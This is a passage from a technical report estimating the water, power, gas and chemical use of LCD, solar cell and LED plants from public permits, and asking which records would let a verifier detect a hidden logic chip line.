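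If 98% of the solvent vapour were destroyed, emissions of 275 tons a year would mean that as much as 13,750 tons of solvent evaporated annually. The actual amount would probably be much lower, because some of the 275 tons would come from boilers and from vapour that escaped collection.

Wright gives a firmer number for one family of solvents, the glycol ethers. The permit capped their use at an average of 38,966 pounds a month, or 234 tons a year. Burning 98% of that would leave under 5 tons, but burning only 95% would leave nearly 12, above the 10-ton threshold at which the site would have become a major source of hazardous pollutants. When the EPA pointed out this risk and asked the state to consider further requirements, the state added the cap on use. That cap is more helpful to a verifier than any limit on emissions, because abatement does not affect it.

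The permits' best-known figure, 942,884 tons a year of potential greenhouse gases, gives little information about panel making, because NF3 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) made up only about 12% of it. Wright also gives the total without NF3, which is 889,929 tons. The difference is 52,955 tons, and US accounting rules at the time counted a ton of NF3 as 17,200 tons of carbon dioxide, so the plant's potential NF3 emissions were about 3.1 tons. Foxconn expected about 5.6 tons of NF3 and SF6 combined, so the other 2.5 tons would be SF6, equivalent to about 57,000 tons of carbon dioxide.

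Most of the rest would have been carbon dioxide from burning natural gas, with some tetrafluoromethane. One commenter at the hearing put the total without the fluorinated gases at more than 700,000 tons. Emitting that much carbon dioxide would take about 400 megawatts of gas burning continuously, more than the electrical load the utilities forecast. Actual use would have been far lower, since permit writers assume every boiler runs at its limit, but a Wisconsin plant would still need a lot of heat. Clean rooms constantly replace the air they exhaust, and in winter the replacement air is cold and dry.

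The permit treated fluorine compounds unevenly. It required 95% control of hydrogen fluoride and set hourly limits for it. For NF3, the state first proposed 75% removal, then dropped the requirement because Wisconsin's rules did not define NF3 as a greenhouse gas. The state also added a limit on total fluorides, but the EPA's test methods detect fluoride that dissolves or reacts in water. NF3 and SF6 barely dissolve, so a plant could pass the test while emitting large amounts of both.

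### Water from Lake Michigan

The site lies partly in the Mississippi River basin, and the Great Lakes Compact, an agreement among the states around the lakes, bans nearly all transfers of lake water to other basins. The city of Racine therefore had to apply for an exception and explain where the water would go. Wisconsin DNR's *City of Racine Diversion* records that the state approved up to 7 million gallons a day in April 2018 and that a judge upheld the approval in June 2019. The department expected 4.3 million gallons a day to return through Racine's sewage works and the other 2.7 million to be lost, mostly through evaporation in cooling towers.

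Both totals include other customers. Behm (2018) put Foxconn's share at 5.8 million gallons a day, of which 2.5 million would not be returned (*Consumptive use coefficient*). Racine's whole system delivered an average of 16.9 million gallons a day in 2016 (The Observatory, *Great Lakes water diversion for Foxconn plant explained, debated*, 2018), so the plant would have added about a third to the city's demand.

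The demand inside the plant was much larger. Racine's consultants, Behm and Maxwell (2018), in *Foxconn's responses to DNR questions regarding water efficiency, cooling, and consumptive use*, passed on the company's estimate that rinsing and cleaning would take about 21 million gallons of purified water a day. Foxconn planned to sort the waste water by contaminant at the machine, treat it and return 85% of it to the purification plant. Fresh water would make up the remaining 15%, or about 3.2 million gallons. Adding the 2.5 million that the cooling towers would evaporate gives

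(0.15 × 21) + 2.5 ≈ 5.7 million gallons a day,

which is close to the 5.8 million that Racine was to supply. Foxconn's own text describes the 5.8 million as process water alone, but the sum works better if cooling is part of it.

Recycling also raises the share of its water that a plant fails to return. Foxconn gave its consumptive use as 36% of 5.8 million gallons, and pointed out that the same evaporation would be only 10% of the 20.6 million it would need without recycling. Behm's figures imply 43%, while the average Behm cites for the industrial category that includes LCD makers is 9%. A verifier therefore can't identify a plant's product from a high consumptive share, because the share reflects recycling.

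In June 2018 Foxconn went further and promised to discharge no liquid process waste. Urban Milwaukee's *Foxconn to Adopt World-Class Water Recycling Technology* says this would have kept 3.5 million gallons a day out of the city's sewage works. The plant's water intake would then have fallen towards the amount it lost to evaporation.

### Electricity and the high-voltage connection

American Transmission Co.'s *Mount Pleasant Tech Interconnection Project* gives an initial estimate of 200 megawatts for the Foxconn plant's electrical demand, up to six times that of Wisconsin's next-largest factory. BizTimes' *ATC cuts up to 23 million from Foxconn project price tag* reports 230 megawatts, with perhaps another 200 from nearby development.

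To serve the campus, the transmission company planned to spend $117 million on a new substation, four 345-kilovolt circuits along a 1.2-mile corridor, a second circuit for a 12-mile line, and an underground 138-kilovolt cable to Foxconn's own substation. The company applied for approval in January 2018 and expected to finish in mid-2020, so anyone reading utility filings would have had more than two years' notice.

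That reader could have learned the plant's size from the filings, but little about its product. Microsoft has since built an AI data centre on land once meant for Foxconn, and expected its first phase to need 450 megawatts, according to the public broadcaster WPR.

The forecast water losses are roughly consistent with the forecast load of 200 to 230 megawatts. Evaporating 36 cubic metres of water a day removes about one megawatt of heat, so losses of 2.5 million gallons a day would remove about 260 megawatts, and Foxconn's lower loss figure of 36% would remove about 220. This agreement doesn't show that either forecast is right, because Foxconn probably supplied the numbers behind both.

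The plant would have taken 4.0 to 4.6 litres of city water per kilowatt-hour, well inside the range for the Arizona logic fabs. It would have used 14 to 17 litres of purified water per kilowatt-hour. Both ratios would be too high if the water forecast covered the finished plant but the "initial" electrical load covered only the first phase.

### Use per square metre of glass

Foxconn calculated its water needs from a production rate that it did not give in its answers to the state. Plans for other Gen 10.5 plants suggest a range from 90,000 sheets a month, at a Foxconn-linked plant in Guangzhou, to 120,000, at the Chinese display maker BOE's plant in Hefei. The table shows the Wisconsin figures divided by the area of glass at each rate, with the two sheets in a finished panel counted as one.

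| Quantity | Plant total | Per m² at 90,000 sheets a month | Per m² at 120,000 sheets a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purified water | 21 million gallons a day | 2.7 m³ | 2.0 m³ |
| City water | 5.8 million gallons a day | 0.74 m³ | 0.55 m³ |
| Water not returned | 2.5 million gallons a day | 0.32 m³ | 0.24 m³ |
| Electricity | 200 MW | 160 kWh | 120 kWh |
| Organic compounds emitted (maximum) | 275 tons a year | 23 g | 17 g |
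| Glycol ethers used (maximum) | 234 tons a year | 20 g | 15 g |

At the higher rate, a sheet of nearly 10 square metres would need about 20 cubic metres of purified water, roughly as much as the process water estimated earlier for one 300-millimetre wafer at TSMC's first fab. The upper bound on evaporated solvent is 0.9 to 1.2 kilograms per square metre.

These estimates have not yet been checked against metered use at a working Gen 10.5 plant. Company-wide averages would be a poor substitute because AUO and Innolux, the two big Taiwanese panel makers, run lines of several generations, and LG Display also makes organic LED panels, which need different steps.

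### Developer, stripper and etchants

A liquid-crystal panel has two glass sheets, one carrying transistors and the other coloured filters, with liquid crystal between them. Behm and Maxwell describe separate production lines for the two sheets, with a thorough rinse between steps, and a third line that joins them. Few of these steps are as demanding as those in a logic fab, but each treats the whole sheet, so chemical use grows with the area of glass.

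Deposition chambers have to be larger than the glass sheet, and display makers buy so much NF3 mainly to clean film off the chamber walls.

Patterning the transistor sheet uses a developer, tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH), usually as a 2.38% solution in water. If each square metre used up one litre at each of five patterning steps, it would consume about 120 grams of TMAH, and a plant processing 40,000 square metres a day would discard nearly five tonnes. Plants can reuse developer several times, so the real amount depends heavily on how they manage it. Bacteria in a treatment plant can turn the nitrogen in TMAH into ammonia and then nitrate, so samples taken downstream may contain only those products.

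After etching, a stripper dissolves the remaining light-sensitive coating. Common strippers combine an amine, such as monoethanolamine, with a glycol ether or another solvent. Large plants often have used stripper distilled and buy it back, so their purchases of new solvent can understate how much they use.

The etchants depend on the metal:

- **Aluminium and molybdenum:** a mixture of phosphoric, nitric and acetic acids
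- **Copper:** usually hydrogen peroxide with other additives
- **Indium tin oxide, the transparent conductor:** often oxalic acid

Most of each metal film ends up in the etchant, because the wiring covers only a small part of the glass. A copper film 500 nanometres thick weighs about 4.5 grams per square metre. If etching removed 85% of two such films, a plant processing 40,000 square metres a day would dissolve about 300 kilograms of copper daily. Copper from a small logic line would be very hard to notice against that amount.

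The amounts of indium are much smaller. A layer of indium tin oxide 50 nanometres thick contains about 0.27 grams of indium per square metre, and etching removes only part of it. Indium and molybdenum together are still better evidence of a display plant than copper is, although some solar cells also have indium in their transparent coatings.

The combined waste water would contain organic matter and nitrogen from developer and stripper, phosphate from the aluminium etchant, fluoride from the gas scrubbers, and traces of metal. It would be unlikely to contain the polishing abrasive or cobalt found at an advanced logic fab.

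Nobody had the chance to test that prediction in Wisconsin. When a member of the public asked about chemicals in the scrubber water, the state's air staff replied that they had no authority over water. Racine would have regulated the discharge, but Wisconsin DNR's *Wisconsin Foxconn Technology Group development project* lists only one application to the city, for about 20,000 gallons a day of domestic waste water and reject water from purification and air-handling equipment.

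### What the site used instead

Murphy (2019) reported in *Foxconn's Gift from Electric Customers* that by August 2019 the project had shrunk to just over 1 million square feet, about 5.5% of the original plan. The state later gave permit coverage to a data centre and to a plant for stamping metal cases and assembling circuit boards.

In their *2025 Report on Water Diversion*, Islam and colleagues (2026) put Racine's industrial water sales to Foxconn at about 48,000 gallons a day, less than 1% of the 5.8 million once forecast. The site discharged no process wastewater. Its water use rose from 0.5 million gallons in December to 3.4 million in September, largely because of landscaping, whereas a panel fab would use water much more steadily.

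Records like these could rule out a Gen 10.5 plant that relied on city water, even though they could not show what the site made. But the share of water not returned would have been misleading. Foxconn returned 12.1 million of the 17.7 million gallons it bought, and the unreturned 31% was close to the 36% it had forecast for a working display factory.

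## Solar cells: silane, acids and fluoride-rich wastewater

Solar plants do far less patterning than display plants, but they buy very large amounts of silane and acid. One of the best-documented examples is a plant that the Canadian company Silfab Solar has been fitting out in an existing warehouse in Fort Mill, South Carolina. Silfab announced a capacity of 1 gigawatt a year, meaning that one year's cells could together generate a gigawatt in full sun. DHEC's *Synthetic Minor Construction Permit*, a summary by the state's environmental regulator at the time, records more than 400 public comments on the project, and the dispute made many documents about it public.

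The figures are design forecasts. After two chemical leaks in March 2026, SCDES, which now regulates the site, reported that Silfab was about to restart commissioning but had not yet begun making cells.

### From bare wafer to finished cell

The state treats the individual process steps as confidential, according to *Statement of Basis* by its permit engineer, Nasol (2024). *Inside Fort Mill's Silfab Solar Factory*, from the local news site Charlotte Stories, lists the chemicals. They fit the usual recipe for TOPCon cells, which have a very thin oxide layer and a silicon film on the back to reduce electrical losses.

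The line starts with wet baths. Potassium hydroxide etches the silicon into tiny pyramids that trap light, and the reaction gives off hydrogen. Hydrochloric and hydrofluoric acid then remove traces of metal and oxide. Acid vapour from the baths goes to two wet scrubbers.

Next, a furnace at about 1,000°C exposes the wafers to boron trichloride. Boron enters the surface and creates the electrical junction, while hydrogen chloride and chlorine leave in the exhaust. The process also coats the wafer in boron-rich glass, which the plant removes with more hydrofluoric acid. The plant grows an oxide layer 1 to 2 nanometres thick on the back of the wafer and covers it with 60 to 100 nanometres of silicon, deposited from silane. Manufacturers add phosphorus to this film from phosphine during deposition or from phosphorus oxychloride in a second furnace.

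Silane and ammonia then deposit silicon nitride, which cuts reflection and gives the cell its blue colour. Much of the silane passes through unreacted. At Silfab, a burner would turn it into silica dust, and a venturi scrubber would then catch the dust by spraying water into fast-moving gas.

Finally, machines print silver and aluminium pastes onto the cell through fine screens, dry them and fire them in a furnace. This step gives off some metal particles and solvent vapour from the pastes.

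The exhaust from a much larger TOPCon plant has a similar composition. JA Solar's project in Dongtai, China, would make 10 gigawatts of cells a year. Its environmental impact report, 江苏科易达环保科技股份有限公司's *东台晶澳太阳能科技有限公司 10GW光伏电池 10GW光伏组件及配套项目*, lists eight pollutants: hydrogen chloride, fluorides, chlorine, nitrogen oxides, ammonia, organic vapours, particulates and hydrogen sulphide, which a wastewater plant can produce.

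### Use per megawatt

SLR International's *Construction Permit Application for Wastewater Facilities* (2024) gives the firmest figures for Silfab. It forecasts an average wastewater flow of 90 cubic metres an hour, and puts hydrofluoric acid use at 7,064 pounds a day in the first phase of production and 11,465 pounds (5.2 tonnes) in the second.

Silane use has to be estimated indirectly. Nasol expects cell manufacturing to produce 4.6 pounds of particulates an hour before the venturi scrubber. Burning a kilogram of silane makes about 1.87 kilograms of silica, so if the particulates were all silica, roughly 10 tonnes of unreacted silane would reach the burner each year. Films on the finished cells would use about 2 tonnes more, assuming 150 nanometres of nitride and 100 nanometres of silicon. The total of 12 tonnes could be too high, because permit calculations assume nonstop operation, or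 too low, because some silicon sticks to the chamber walls.

The table is based on an assumed output of 1 gigawatt a year for the second phase and an assumed cell efficiency of 25%, at which a megawatt of cells covers 4,000 square metres. The electricity row is based on an assumed 60 megawatt-hours per megawatt of cells, which is plausible for a new cell line.

| Quantity | Silfab, second phase | Per megawatt of cells | Per m² | Plant of 10 gigawatts |
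|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrofluoric acid (undiluted) | 5.2 tonnes a day | 1.9 tonnes | 0.47 kg | 52 tonnes a day |
| Wastewater | 2,160 m³ a day | 790 m³ | 0.2 m³ | 21,600 m³ a day |
| Silane | 12 tonnes a year | 12 kg | 3 g | 120 tonnes a year |
| Electricity | 7 MW | 60 MWh | 15 kWh | 68 MW |

A 5-gigawatt plant would use half the amounts in the last column. A Chinese plant might discharge less water than the table suggests, because the Dongtai project would filter its dilute acid and alkaline rinse water and return it to its pure-water plant.

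Charlotte Stories gives Silfab's water use as more than 1.2 million gallons a day, about twice the wastewater forecast. Evaporation can't explain the gap, because removing 7 megawatts of heat would evaporate only about 250 cubic metres (66,000 gallons) a day. The purification membranes would reject some water, but the news figure may be a peak flow or a mistake.

### Silane compared with logic and display plants

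The following estimates put the Silfab figure beside the other two kinds of plant.

| Plant | Silane per m² of product | Silane per year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, 1 gigawatt | 3 g | 12 tonnes |
| Solar, 10 gigawatts | 3 g | 120 tonnes |
| Gen 10.5 display, 40,000 m² a day | 8 g | 110 tonnes |
| Logic, 20,000 wafer starts per month | 40 g | 0.7 tonnes |

For the display plant, the calculation assumes 600 nanometres of nitride and 200 of silicon on the transistor sheet, with a fifth of the silane ending up in the films, about the same share as at Silfab. For the logic fab, it assumes that each wafer receives 3 micrometres of silane-based film in total and that a tenth of the silane ends up in the film. The silane estimate for the logic fab could easily be wrong by several times, but even if it were ten times too low, the fab would need only about 6% as much silane as a 10-gigawatt solar plant.

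Per square metre, processor wafers at TSMC's first Arizona fab take roughly 2,000 times as much water and 4,000 times as much electricity as solar cells, but only about 13 times as much silane. Most of the water and power goes into repeating hundreds of steps, many of which use no silane. A solar plant's normal silane deliveries could therefore supply a logic line without a noticeable increase, though the line might need a purer grade from separate cylinders or an on-site purifier. The solar plant would have far too little electricity to spare, because TSMC's first fab would draw 119 megawatts on average, compared with an estimated 68 megawatts for 10 gigawatts of solar cells.

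The solar plant's water would not be clean enough for a logic line either. Solar cells need rinse water with few ions, but their printed contacts are tens of micrometres wide, so a particle or trace of organic matter that would ruin a transistor usually does no harm. A logic line could take the plant's deionised water and purify it further with ultraviolet lamps, degassing membranes and very fine filters. This equipment would all fit indoors, so purchase orders would be the best evidence of it.

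Gases are a bigger problem for anyone hiding a logic line in a solar plant. The University of South Carolina's *Health Risk Assessment* (2025), which modelled accidental releases from the Silfab site for a citizens' group, covers silane, ammonia, hydrochloric acid, hydrofluoric acid and nitrous oxide. A logic line would also need fluorocarbons and hydrogen bromide for etching, tungsten hexafluoride for contacts, and laser gases for its lithography machines. It would probably need NF3 to clean its deposition chambers. The quantities might be small, but a solar plant would have little reason to buy most of these gases.

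### NF3 and thin-film silicon

Some older solar plants used NF3, so the gas would have been poor evidence of a logic line there. Thin-film silicon makers deposited the whole cell from silane onto large glass sheets, much as display makers deposit their transistors, and used NF3 to clean the silicon off the chamber walls. Crystalline-silicon cells now dominate the market, and their makers mostly clean wafer carriers in acid instead, although emission inventories have default factors for fluorinated gases from solar cells.

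A 2008 trade estimate put thin-film silicon's use of NF3 at one ton per megawatt. The best measurements from the period are of emissions. Fthenakis and colleagues (2010) took them at a major NF3 producer and a maker of solar manufacturing equipment for *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions from Photovoltaics*. They calculated that making and using NF3 added the equivalent of 2 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of solar electricity for cells with a single layer of amorphous silicon, and 7 grams for tandem cells, which add a thicker layer of crystalline grains.

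Those results allow a rough check of the trade estimate. If a megawatt of panels generated about 40 million kilowatt-hours over 30 years, 2 to 7 grams per kilowatt-hour would correspond to 5 to 16 kilograms of released NF3. This is an upper limit, because the grams include carbon dioxide from the energy used to make the gas. If the plants used a ton of NF3 per megawatt, they and their suppliers together would have had to release less than about 2% of it. Good abatement can achieve that, so the measurements don't rule out the trade estimate. The measurements came from companies with an interest in showing that emissions could be low, not from a range of working solar plants.

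Chemistry gives a better check on the amount of NF3 used. Removing a kilogram of silicon takes at least 3.4 kilograms of NF3. If as much silicon collected on the chamber walls as on the panel, a tandem cell with 2 micrometres of silicon would need at least about 160 kilograms of NF3 per megawatt, and a single-layer cell about 35. Real cleaning uses more than this minimum, so one ton per megawatt is believable as a high figure for tandem cells but looks far too high for single-layer ones.

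### Fluoride in the sludge and chloride in the sewer

SLR International describes Silfab's waste water as mainly deionised water, hydrofluoric and hydrochloric acid, potassium hydroxide, hydrogen peroxide and a texturing additive. In the second phase, it would contain about 2.3 grams of fluoride per litre before treatment if the flow stayed at 90 cubic metres an hour. The treatment plant would add calcium chloride, raise the pH until calcium fluoride formed, let the solids settle and squeeze the water out of them in a filter press. The remaining water would go to Rock Hill's city sewer.

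Nearly all the fluoride would leave by road as calcium fluoride sludge. SLR International forecasts 22,371 pounds of calcium fluoride a day, which would make about 20 tonnes of wet sludge, roughly one truckload. This kind of treatment typically leaves 10 to 20 milligrams of fluoride per litre of wastewater, so less than 1% of the original fluoride would reach the sewer. Silfab's two acid storage tanks hold less than a week's supply at second-phase rates, and a 10-gigawatt plant would need several tankers of acid a day.

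The treatment would also add about 9 tonnes of chloride a day to the water, because each fluoride ion that calcium removes leaves a chloride ion behind. The added concentration would be about 4 grams per litre, roughly a fifth of that in seawater, not counting chloride from any hydrochloric acid. Two plants making similar cells could have very different salt levels in their wastewater, because a plant that used lime would add no chloride this way. A former Canadian Solar plant in Indiana has applied to install a lime silo, according to IDEM's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026).

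Nitrate also varies. Manufacturers textured older multicrystalline cells with a mixture of nitric and hydrofluoric acid, which left nitrate in the waste. Charlotte Stories lists nitric acid among Silfab's chemicals, but SLR International does not, so nitrate at Silfab would probably be low. Silver should also be scarce. A gigawatt of TOPCon cells takes very roughly 10 tonnes of it, but printing is a dry process and almost all the metal stays on the cells. Only screen cleaning and broken cells would put traces in the water.

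A solar cell plant's wastewater would have no obvious source of cobalt, polishing slurry, azoles from copper polishing or the developer TMAH. TMAH is normal at a display plant, but at a solar plant it would suggest photolithography. The sample would have to come from upstream of any biological treatment, because treatment breaks TMAH down into nitrogen compounds that would be unremarkable at a plant like Dongtai, where the wastewater is already expected to contain nitrogen. Copper would be weaker evidence, since some cell makers are replacing silver with plated copper. Silica would be weaker still, because texturing dissolves silicon.

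### What permits and chemical declarations reveal

The amount of hydrogen fluoride leaving the stack would be a poor guide to the size of the process. Nasol expects 9.3 tons of it a year to evaporate at Silfab and 0.38 tons to get through the scrubbers, less than 0.02% of the acid used. Silfab's modelling, which DHEC reviewed, still gives a peak of 1.74 micrograms per cubic metre in outside air, 85% of the state limit, so an instrument near the fence might detect it.

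But a solar plant that makes no cells can release nearly as much. Georgia EPD's *Air Quality Permit* for the Qcells factory near Cartersville covered only module assembly, in which machines solder finished cells together and seal them under glass. Under the permit's provisional emission factors, making 3.3 gigawatts of modules a year would release about 0.31 tons of hydrogen fluoride. Qcells has since added cell lines there, which began production in June 2026 according to Hanwha's *Qcells begins solar cell manufacturing* (2026). Someone monitoring only hydrogen fluoride might have missed the change.

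US industry codes group solar plants with fabs. Silfab has the code 3674, and Georgia EPD's *EPD Public Advisory* (2023) describes the Qcells factory under that code's title, "Semiconductors and Related Devices". China puts the Dongtai plant in a separate class for photovoltaic equipment. SCDES, the South Carolina regulator, tells residents in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the semiconductor industry uses the same types of chemicals as solar manufacturers and has similar emissions.

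Accident-prevention rules produce more specific records, but with large gaps. A US plant must file a risk management plan, part of which is public, if it holds more than 10,000 pounds of silane. Silfab had to file because it planned two trailers of 13,228 pounds each. A logic fab using 0.7 tonnes (about 1,500 pounds) a year could store a full year's supply and stay below the threshold. Hydrofluoric acid counts only at concentrations of 50% or more, so Silfab's 49% acid does not count. Outsiders learned that silane and ammonia had arrived by March 5, 2026 only because the state's agreement with Silfab after the leaks included this detail, as Tega Cay Sun's *SCDES and Silfab Solar Sign Compliance Agreement Following Fort Mill Spills* (2026) shows.

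Permits can also lag behind construction. Indiana's environmental agency, IDEM, found that the former Canadian Solar plant had built and run three boilers before it had the right permit, and a few cabinets of specialty gas would be much easier to overlook than boilers.

Phosphorus oxychloride looks more promising because it is listed in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemicals with large commercial uses that could also help to make weapons. Governments must declare each site that produces more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical a year, along with national totals for production, imports and exports. But the treaty doesn't require declarations from factories that only use the chemical, and the details of site declarations are generally confidential.

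The amounts would be too small to find in the national totals. At typical furnace settings, a load of 1,200 wafers needs about 7 grams, so making a gigawatt of cells a year would take less than a tonne, while makers of flame retardants and pesticides use thousands of tonnes. A supplier's delivery records would be more useful, but mainly for confirming that a plant makes solar cells, because modern logic fabs add most of their phosphorus with ion beams or during film growth, usually from phosphine, which is not on the treaty's schedules.

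## LEDs: ammonia, hydrogen and arsine

LED plants use ammonia and hydrogen by the tanker load but need very little silane, which solar plants buy in bulk. Plants that make red or infrared LEDs also use arsine, a very poisonous compound of arsenic and hydrogen that logic fabs use too.

The main public inventory of LED production is in *Life-Cycle Assessment of Energy and Environmental Impacts of LED Lighting Products* (Scholand and Dillon, 2012), compiled for the US Department of Energy. It covers blue LEDs on three-inch (76 mm) sapphire wafers, with quantities from two consultancies. It omits direct emissions for lack of data and contains errors, such as oxygen use of two cubic metres per wafer in one table and two litres in another. Since 2012 manufacturers have moved to larger wafers, and some now recover their ammonia and hydrogen. The inventory is therefore a better guide to proportions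 than to exact amounts.

### How a reactor grows the crystal

In MOCVD, the wafers lie on a heated plate in a sealed chamber. Hydrogen carries in the vapour of trimethylgallium, a liquid gallium compound, and ammonia flows in alongside it. The heat breaks up both compounds. Gallium and nitrogen atoms then join on the wafer as gallium nitride, and a pump draws out methane, hydrogen and unused ammonia.

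Scholand and Dillon describe a run that starts by baking the sapphire in hydrogen and ammonia. The reactor cools to about 550°C to grow a thin seed layer and heats to 1,200°C to stabilise it. It then grows the thickest layer, nearly 4 micrometres of gallium nitride, which uses most of the ammonia and gallium. A trace of silane adds silicon to this layer to supply electrons. At 750 to 850°C, the reactor grows alternating films of gallium nitride and indium gallium nitride, a few nanometres thick, which will emit the light. A top layer containing aluminium completes the crystal. The plant then patterns the wafer four times, adds metal contacts, grinds the sapphire thin and cuts out the diodes.

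Each wafer uses 447 grams of ammonia and 1.47 grams of trimethylgallium. That is about 2,000 ammonia molecules for every gallium atom, although the finished crystal has one nitrogen atom per gallium atom. The layer thickness implies that roughly one gallium atom in nine ends up in the crystal, compared with the nitrogen from one ammonia molecule in 19,000.

The reactor needs this excess partly because ammonia is hard to break up, and nitrogen atoms that pair with each other form ordinary nitrogen gas, which is too stable to help. The crystal also decomposes at these temperatures. A presentation by Atomic Precision (2019) explains that hydrogen strips nitrogen out of it:

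2GaN + 3H₂ ⇌ 2Ga + 2NH₃

Extra ammonia pushes the reaction back to the left.

### What 50 reactors use in a year

Atomic Precision puts the ammonia flow at about 50 litres a minute during a five-hour run with 24 three-inch wafers, or about 475 grams per wafer. This is close to Scholand and Dillon's 447 grams. If ammonia flows at that rate 60% of the time, a reactor uses 15.8 million litres a year, or 12 tonnes. *High-purity gases have a key role in LED manufacturing* (Tolia and Travis, 2012) gives about 10 tonnes. It was written from a gas supplier's point of view, but the agreement makes its figure believable.

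They also reported that new LED plants often had more than 50 reactors. The table assumes 50, each using 10 tonnes of ammonia a year, and scales the other inputs from Scholand and Dillon's figures. The plant would process about 1.1 million three-inch wafers a year.

| Input | Per wafer | Plant with 50 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 447 g | 500 tonnes |
| Hydrogen | 136 g | 150 tonnes |
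| Trimethylgallium | 1.47 g | 1.6 tonnes |
| Silane | 0.24 g | 0.3 tonnes |
| UPW | 240 litres | 270,000 m³ |
| Electricity | 42.6 kWh | 48 GWh |

The hydrogen comes to about 420 kilograms a day, nearly as much as the estimated seven EUV scanners at TSMC's first Arizona fab would use. Even the plant's normal use might not show up in deliveries. Tolia and Travis explain that some plants buy liquid hydrogen or trailers of compressed gas, but a large plant may find it cheaper to make hydrogen on site from natural gas.

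The containers in which a plant receives ammonia give a rough idea of its size. Air Liquide's product page *Ammonia* lists cylinders for customers using less than 100 kilograms a month and 930-litre tanks for those using less than 8 tonnes. The 50-reactor plant would use about 42 tonnes a month and need larger tank containers. It would buy more than it uses, because plants typically leave more than 10% of the ammonia in the container to avoid the moisture that collects in the remaining liquid. A logic line also needs ammonia, mainly for nitride films, but that demand would be hard to notice among an LED plant's normal deliveries.

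### Red and infrared LEDs

White LEDs are usually blue LEDs under a yellow phosphor, so a plant making only blue and white LEDs does not need arsine. Red LEDs are made mostly of aluminium, gallium, indium and phosphorus, and are grown on gallium arsenide wafers. The reactors that grow them use phosphine for the phosphorus and arsine for the layers that contain arsenic. Many infrared LEDs are mainly arsenide and need proportionally more arsine.

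Plessey Semiconductors' *Permit Variation Supporting Document* (2025) requests permission to add two reactors for red microLEDs, tiny diodes for displays, at a British pilot plant near Plymouth that already grows gallium nitride. The company expects the two reactors to use about 108 kilograms of arsine and 350 kilograms of phosphine a year, along with roughly 10 kilograms each of the gallium, indium and aluminium compounds. That is about 40 gas molecules per metal atom. The ratio is far below the 2,000 for gallium nitride because arsine and phosphine break up more readily than ammonia.

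A logic fab instead uses arsine in ion implantation, where a machine turns a little of the gas into a beam and fires arsenic atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. If each 300-millimetre wafer received 10¹⁶ arsenic atoms per square centimetre over all its implants, it would hold about 0.9 milligrams of arsenic, and a fab with 20,000 wafer starts per month would implant about 0.2 kilograms a year. Most of the gas never reaches a wafer. If 3% did, the fab would use about 7 kilograms a year. Growing silicon films that contain arsenic could raise that several times, but probably not to the level of Plessey's two reactors.

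| Plant | Arsine per year | Usual container |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and white LEDs | None | None |
| Silicon solar cells or LCD panels | Little or none | None |
| Logic, 20,000 wafer starts per month | About 7 kg for implantation | Cylinders holding under 1 kg |
| Red LEDs, Plessey's two reactors | 108 kg | Cylinders holding 27 kg |
| Red LEDs, 50 reactors at Plessey's rate | 2.7 tonnes | About 100 cylinders of 27 kg |

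### What an arsine delivery would prove

The type of container arsine comes in is better evidence of how a plant uses it than the presence of the gas alone. Implanters usually draw arsine from small cylinders in which a porous solid holds the gas below atmospheric pressure, so that a leak draws air in rather than releasing the toxic gas. Regular deliveries of these cylinders to a plant that claimed to make only blue LEDs, solar cells or LCD panels would be strong evidence of ion implantation into silicon. They would not show that the plant made processors, since makers of memory, image sensors and power chips also implant arsenic.

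A 27-kilogram cylinder of arsine at the same plant would point to crystal growth. The most likely explanation would be undeclared production of red or infrared LEDs, or perhaps of lasers, radio chips or satellite solar cells, which also use arsenide crystals.

At a plant that openly made red LEDs, the arsine total would be useless, because seven kilograms is only about 0.3% of 2.7 tonnes, much less than the yearly variation in production. A careful operator could also feed an implanter from an ordinary high-pressure cylinder instead of ordering the small ones. Finding no arsine would prove little at any plant, because implanters can use solid arsenic and chipmakers can replace arsenic with phosphorus in many steps.

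Even accurate sales records might not show where arsine is used. Plessey Semiconductors will keep only two arsine cylinders at the plant, to stay below the limits in major-accident rules, and store further supplies in another company's warehouse. The plant would use 108 kilograms a year, which is only four cylinders. A verifier who had records of the supplier's sales to the warehouse, but not of the onward deliveries, could not tell which of the warehouse's customers used the gas.

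### Exhaust and waste water at San'an's Quanzhou site

The Chinese company San'an (三安光电) has sold more LED chips than any other company since 2021, according to its sustainability report, *2025 年度可持续发展报告* (2026). Its Quanzhou site is a useful case because it combines LED production with chipmaking. The subsidiary that runs the site, 泉州三安半导体科技有限公司, described it in an environmental filing for a small plastics line. One part of the site grows gallium nitride, another grows gallium arsenide, and a third makes radio, filter and power chips, which are much simpler than processors.

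The filing lists the same three kinds of exhaust for the chip workshops and for LED processing: ammonia, acid gases and solvent vapour. An outsider therefore could not tell from the exhaust which workshops make chips. Only the arsenide growth area has a distinctive stream, which contains arsine and phosphine. That stream passes through a burner, activated carbon and a wet electrostatic precipitator, which uses electric charge to catch fine particles.

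Scrubbing 500 tonnes of ammonia with sulphuric acid would produce up to 1,900 tonnes of ammonium sulphate. San'an instead recovers ammonia through membranes or by washing, and sells the solution. The whole company recovered 55,395 tonnes of ammonia water in 2025. If that was a 20% solution, it contained about 11,000 tonnes of ammonia, the amount 1,100 reactors would use at 10 tonnes each. Tankers leaving a plant with the solution would be good evidence of large-scale gallium nitride growth.

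Some plants burn the exhaust, which converts most of the ammonia to nitrogen and water but forms some nitrogen oxides. LEDs Magazine's *Exhaust gas abatement*, which promotes one vendor's burners, claims that a burner can treat four times as much gas as a water scrubber of similar size. Burning also disposes of the hydrogen. San'an removes the ammonia, purifies the hydrogen and returns it to the reactors, so it uses more hydrogen than it buys.

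The Quanzhou site reported releasing 27 tonnes of ammonia to the air in 2023, with quarterly releases of 12.1, 12.5, 2.1 and 0.4 tonnes. The thirtyfold fall from the second quarter to the fourth is much more likely to reflect better treatment or a change in measurement than a collapse in production, so ammonia emissions would be a poor measure of how many reactors were running.

The site treats about 2,400 tonnes of general wastewater a day in one plant and about 2,500 tonnes a day of arsenic-bearing wastewater from the arsenide and chip workshops in another. It reported discharging 25.6 kilograms of arsenic to the industrial park's sewage works in 2023 and releasing 8.5 kilograms to the air. The arsenic sent to the sewage works averages about 0.03 milligrams per litre if divided by the flow through the arsenic plant. The water data are not fully reliable, because the company reported 6.7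 tonnes of ammonia nitrogen but only 1.4 kilograms of total nitrogen, which should include the ammonia.

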